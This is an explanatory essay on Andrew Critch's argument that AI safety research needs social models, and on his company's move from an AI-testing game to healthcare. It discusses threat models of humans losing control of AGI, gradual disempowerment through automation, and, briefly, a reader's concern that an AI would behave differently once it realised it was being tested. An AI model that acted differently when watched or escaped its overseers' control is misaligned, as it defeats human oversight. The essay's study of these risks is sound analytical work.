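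Some of the proposed remedies are technical. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military AI systems have robust safeguards against taking part in coups, including principles against attacking civilians and a requirement that several independent people authorise extreme actions. In the interview, Hadshar favoured giving more than one branch of government access to the best AI. These proposals are close to what Critch asks for, since they start from who might seize power and work back to what engineers should build. But the safeguards require an AI that sometimes disobeys, so somebody has to decide what counts as a coup, and a government could train its systems to treat a peaceful protest as one.

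Not everyone agrees that concentration of power should be prevented. In a discussion of the subject, one commenter said that if AI makes weapons cheap and attack easier than defence, somebody will have to restrict who can have the most powerful systems and have the power to enforce those limits. A researcher who accepts this might favour tight control by a few, while one who fears dictatorship would want the opposite. Both researchers have a social model, so having one is not enough to decide which research to do.

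### Similar arguments elsewhere

The idea that safety depends on a system's surroundings is much older than Critch's post. Engineers have dealt with accidents in partly automated systems for decades, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to apply their experience to AI. Its central claim is that the design of the model or algorithm alone can't make an AI system safe, and that engineers have to analyse hazards from end to end, including the people affected and the formal and informal institutions in which the system operates.

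Critch does not offer such a method. However, it works best when the engineer knows where the system will be used. A team that automates a chemical plant can visit the plant and talk to the operators, but a researcher who publishes a new alignment technique may have no idea who will be using it in two years. This is the main reason Critch's advice is difficult to follow.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue in their 2024 article "AI safety is not a model property" that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary one, so a model asked to write one often can't detect its purpose. Critch would agree that context matters, but he writes about research results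 rather than finished products, and he takes no position on where the defences should go.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a property of the model. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it, and that deciding where takes skill and careful thought. For instance, a model that knows nothing useful about making biological weapons is safer in almost anyone's hands. This counts against a crude reading of Critch in which technical properties hardly matter. It doesn't undermine his advice, because a developer choosing between changing the model and changing the setting needs to know something about the setting.

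Richard Ngo, whose definition of alignment research avoids any claim about its effects, wrote about the politics of the field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to gain it power whatever its members intend. For example, it raises large sums of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to keep some research from being released. Ngo accepts that nobody achieves much without some of this, but thinks the community does more of it than most comparable movements. Outsiders find it hard to tell good intentions from ambition when both lead to the same behaviour. Critch mostly asks researchers to predict what other people will do with their work. If Ngo is right, researchers also need to predict how those people will react to them.

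## How does the post fit Critch's move from alignment research to healthcare?

Critch's June 2024 post gives no worked example of a social model, but an essay he posted on LessWrong on 12 October comes close to one. It explains why he was running a healthcare company while he thought AI would probably kill everyone. He wrote that positive responses to the June post had encouraged him to say more about approaches to AI risk that are neither technical nor governmental. The June post doesn't mention the company, so the link between the post and the company comes from the October essay.

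### From one AI system to many

Critch says he began working on AI control in 2012, while finishing his doctorate, by trying to build and fund a community of people who knew about the problem. He spent about a year as an algorithmic stock trader, then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015. Around that time he concluded that people would neglect "multipolar" risks, which come from many AI systems and their owners interacting, even more than the risk of a single system getting out of hand. His reason was that multipolar risks are harder to define as a research problem.

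Critch tried game theory first. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he started in 2017, he worked on "open-source" game theory, the study of agents that can read each other's source code. Such an agent can check whether its opponent will return a favour, whereas people usually have to trust what others tell them.

Critch had already made most of the June post's argument in earlier writings. In November 2020 he posted a ranking of AI research areas, scoring each out of ten for how much it would help humanity survive. He gave preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, a one because he expected companies to use it mainly to model their customers well enough to sell them things. The June post uses the same kind of reasoning but doesn't limit it to a single field. He gave interpretability an eight, which fits his insistence in 2024 that he was not arguing against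 any particular area of research.

The 2021 post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" describes companies that hand over more and more of their management to AI because competitors who do so are faster. The companies come to trade mostly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published TASRA, which classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible. It begins with harms for which nobody in particular is responsible.

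Critch's June thesis restated an earlier view, and he had changed jobs well before writing it. He says he took most of 2012 to 2021 to realise that he should be building a business that grows by helping people.

### A video game for testing AI

His business partners were Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. In 2022 Encultured AI described itself as a for-profit start-up with a public-benefit mission, whose main strategy was to build a platform for AI safety and alignment experiments. The founders wanted many people on the platform, because testing whether an AI can align its values with another agent's is more interesting when that agent is human. They considered paying participants but decided to offer a service that people would want anyway.

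In August 2022 Encultured AI published a comparison of six possible services. One criterion was whether the service would allow tests of an AI helping someone with a physical body.

| Service | Tests of physical help? | Good source of training data? | Can the company grow safely? | Unlikely to alarm rival powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | In simulation | Yes | Yes | Potentially |
| Healthcare | Yes | Difficult | Yes | Yes |
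| Agriculture | Yes | Weak | Perhaps | Yes |
| Therapy | No | Difficult | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Social media | No | Yes | Perhaps | Not really |
| Education | No | Yes | Less easily | Not really |

The reasoning behind the table is already a small social model. Education did badly in the table partly because parents and governments pay for it while children and students use it, so a company could grow without serving its users well. A government might also see a rival's progress in teaching software as progress in propaganda. Healthcare "came close to being our top choice" and fell short only because privacy laws make patient data hard to obtain.

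The founders chose a video game. A week later, Encultured AI explained how the game would work as a safety test. If an experimental AI ruined the fun for everyone, perhaps by wrecking things in the game or changing the players' culture in ways they disliked, the company could say that the AI probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world. If the game succeeded, the company hoped to challenge the top AI laboratories to have their systems play it in a way that people ended up endorsing.

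This test suits Critch's views because an AI could obey its own user perfectly and still fail by spoiling the game for everyone else. One reader objected that any AI as clever as a person would realise it was in a game, especially with members of the public talking to it, so its behaviour there would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. This is a serious problem if an AI passes, but it matters less if one fails, which was the case the company had emphasised.

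Other readers doubted that the game would ever exist. The announcement didn't describe what players would do in it. One reader, who had tried for years to make games without finishing even a small prototype, gave about 80 percent odds that the founders would be shocked by how hard it was and give up within a year.

### The change of business

The company did drop the game. By about July 2024, Sailor Sega Saturn, a commenter in a scornful online discussion, was quoting the company's blog on its move to healthcare. Critch's post had appeared only weeks earlier, in June, so the company could have announced the move shortly before or after it. Since the founders had nearly chosen healthcare two years earlier, Critch was probably at least considering the change when he wrote the post.

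According to the blog, the founders had come to see healthcare as "a likely next step for us after gaming". Their aim for 2027 and beyond was "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that can repair damage to cells, organs, people and perhaps groups of people. They suggested that treating autoimmune disease and mending breakdowns in social and political systems might require similar theories. Sailor Sega Saturn took this to mean that they knew nothing about healthcare and wanted American healthcare money. The charge of greed fits poorly with Critch's record, since he had been working on AI risk for over a decade, but the comparison between an immune system and a political system is very loose.

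Two years after the game was announced, a reader asked Critch for a post-mortem and for his opinion on whether another team should take up the idea. The request still had no reply in July 2026. This is a pity, because knowing whether the obstacle was money, technology or game design would help others who want to test AI systems on large groups of people.

### Two routes to extinction

In the October 2024 essay, Critch gave humanity a 15 percent chance of surviving the development of AI. He was 80 percent confident that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. He saw a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and go extinct as a result, and he thought most of this danger fell before 2030. He saw a further 50 percent chance of extinction through what he calls industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of industries until the economy no longer needs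 or serves people. On that path, he expected the outcome to be decided in the 2030s and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three.

These are Critch's own forecasts from 2024. He doesn't derive them, and he told readers that he didn't expect debate to change his mind about when AGI would arrive. But they largely explain his choice of work. Out of every 100 futures he forecasts, humanity survives the first danger in 65 and dies out later in 50 of those 65, which is a chance of about 77 percent. If somebody solved the control problem completely, and the people this saved then faced the same later danger as everyone else, the total risk would fall only from 85 percent to 77. Halving the risk of industrial dehumanization would reduce the total to 60, although nobody knows how to do that.

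Critch divides industries into two groups. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. If AI can do all the work in the first group, those industries can supply each other with little need for human workers or customers. For example, mines can supply factories, and factories can build mining equipment.

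This can happen only if some people let it, and Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to do so. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning that they foresee machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes and accept it. These people would become more powerful as the economy changed, until it replaced them too. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already feel this way. The estimate is weak because colleagues who choose to discuss extinction with Critch are not a random sample. The attitude does exist, though. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

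Critch's list of what leads people to successionism is broader than his definition of it. The list includes hatred of humanity, devotion to a transhumanist future, love for an AI companion, and parental feelings towards AI systems. It also includes selfishness and shortsightedness, which he illustrates by comparing successionists to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. Such an executive hasn't accepted the end of the human race and may never have thought about it. Including selfishness and shortsightedness makes Critch's forecast more believable, because greed is far more common than a wish for extinction, but it also means that "successionism" covers people with little in common, much like the words he complained about in June.

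Making AI obedient doesn't remove this danger, because the machines may be doing what their owners ask. Critch is glad that people work on obedience, and thinks it does much to address the risk of losing control of the first AGI systems. But obedience could well increase the later risk, since no company would hand a port or a mine to machines that ignore instructions. The June thesis lacked supporting facts about who will receive a successful alignment technique, what they will do with it, and why that might be fatal. Here Critch supplies them, at least as forecasts.

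### Why healthcare might help

Critch's remedy is to keep the human economy rich and influential. "Regulatory capture" normally means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critch wants humanity to do the same, as a special interest group competing with machines. Businesses that depend on living, healthy customers have a motive to lobby for policies that keep people that way, and if they gain enough from AI over the next few years, they may be able to afford to do so. He also favours social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, but he thinks people worried about AI have neglected business. He cites ChatGPT, which he says did far more to make people aware of AGI than all the earlier reports and arguments. This is good evidence that products change attitudes, though ChatGPT also set off the commercial race that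 worries him.

Critch prefers healthcare to other human industries partly for reasons already in the 2022 table. Rival powers are unlikely to panic about each other's hospitals, and caring for patients raises practical questions about alignment, such as how an AI can help people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. The old drawback, the difficulty of getting training data, now matters much less because, he says, the company doesn't train AI on sensitive patient data. The healthcare business is supposed to help by treating people well and growing, whereas the game was supposed to test other companies' AI systems before they could do harm.

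The business now trades as HealthcareAgents. A patient can hire it to gather their medical records, research a health question and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. According to Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, the business also offers support for clinicians, most clients are in the United States, and BayesMed is one of several names the company is trying out. Critch also lists theMultiplicity.ai among his full-time work. In the October essay, he said he still spent a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem, which he considered more urgent than industrial dehumanization but much less neglected.

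By the June post's standard, the company needs its own social model, because useful AI products can bring AGI closer. Critch anticipates the criticism that such work "feeds" the AI industry and considers that criticism too harsh. He argues that the more good people can do with existing models, the less tempted they will be to gamble on superintelligence to solve their problems. That may be true of some patients and voters, but investors could easily conclude that a more powerful model would be worth even more.

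### Could people keep their hold on the economy?

In the first objection in the comments, a reader argued that AI powerful enough to cause extinction through loss of control would also make industrial dehumanization redundant. Even if people nominally solved the control problem, somebody would probably use the technology to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose, long before the economy squeezed them out. Critch replied that he had kept the categories separate, counting any extinction that begins with a loss of control in the 35 percent. He agreed that an extinction complete by 2035 would most likely start that way, but said that industrial dehumanization, the slower route, mattered because he was looking as far ahead as 2050. His reply clarifies how he counts the two risks, but it doesn't explain why a world full of obedient and extremely powerful AI would avoid a sudden catastrophe for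 another decade or two.

The same reader asked how people could keep control of the rules without economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that almost by definition humanity has to keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. He thought people still had some of that power in healthcare because they are the final customers. But customers have influence only while they can pay. If AI takes over most work, many patients will depend on savings, shares in the machine economy or a government that still wants to support them, and Critch doesn't say which he expects to last.

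Several readers doubted that the balance between the two kinds of industry was the right thing to protect. One said machines can expand so quickly that anything specifically human would soon be tiny by comparison, whatever it was called. Another was willing to bet that a flaw would appear as soon as Critch worked out the plan in detail. Critch had already conceded part of this by giving humanity only a 15 percent chance of surviving and describing his work as an attempt to raise it.

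Another reader thought Critch was worrying about the wrong bottleneck. The reader argued that the people with most of the economic and political power strongly oppose human extinction, so they would act if they agreed that it was coming and knew which policies would stop it. On this view, AI that helps people reason and reach agreement might do more good than AI that helps them prepare for a doctor's appointment. The argument is strongest in Critch's own scenario, where people have years between the arrival of AGI and extinction.

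In a later review, another reader wrote that they had never believed the theory of change and still didn't. They thought the essay didn't make a full case for it and probably hadn't persuaded anyone to do this work for the right reasons. That seems like a fair criticism of the business plan, though others have made a better case for worrying about the danger it addresses.

### Gradual disempowerment

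In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, including David Krueger, published "Gradual Disempowerment", which reaches a similar conclusion without relying on successionists. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people become less able to correct this through votes and consumer choices. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others. For instance, a company with an automated workforce can use its profits to lobby for rules that suit it.

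This argument is stronger than Critch's because it assumes only ordinary competition, not his estimate of how many people would accept extinction. But it also counts against his remedy. A hospital chain competes for capital and cheap labour like any other company, and if its patients lose their incomes, it has a commercial reason to look for customers elsewhere.

Kulveit returned to successionism in October 2025, in an essay about why the idea spreads, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) released as a podcast episode. Its outline lists several pressures that make people receptive. For example, people building a dangerous technology want to see themselves as heroes, and others feel sad about becoming obsolete or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Ideas that belittle humanity or make its replacement seem inevitable can relieve that discomfort. If this is correct, successionism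 could spread as AI improves, even without better arguments for it. Critch's suggestion of events and movements that leave people glad to be human would then be a more direct response than a healthcare company.
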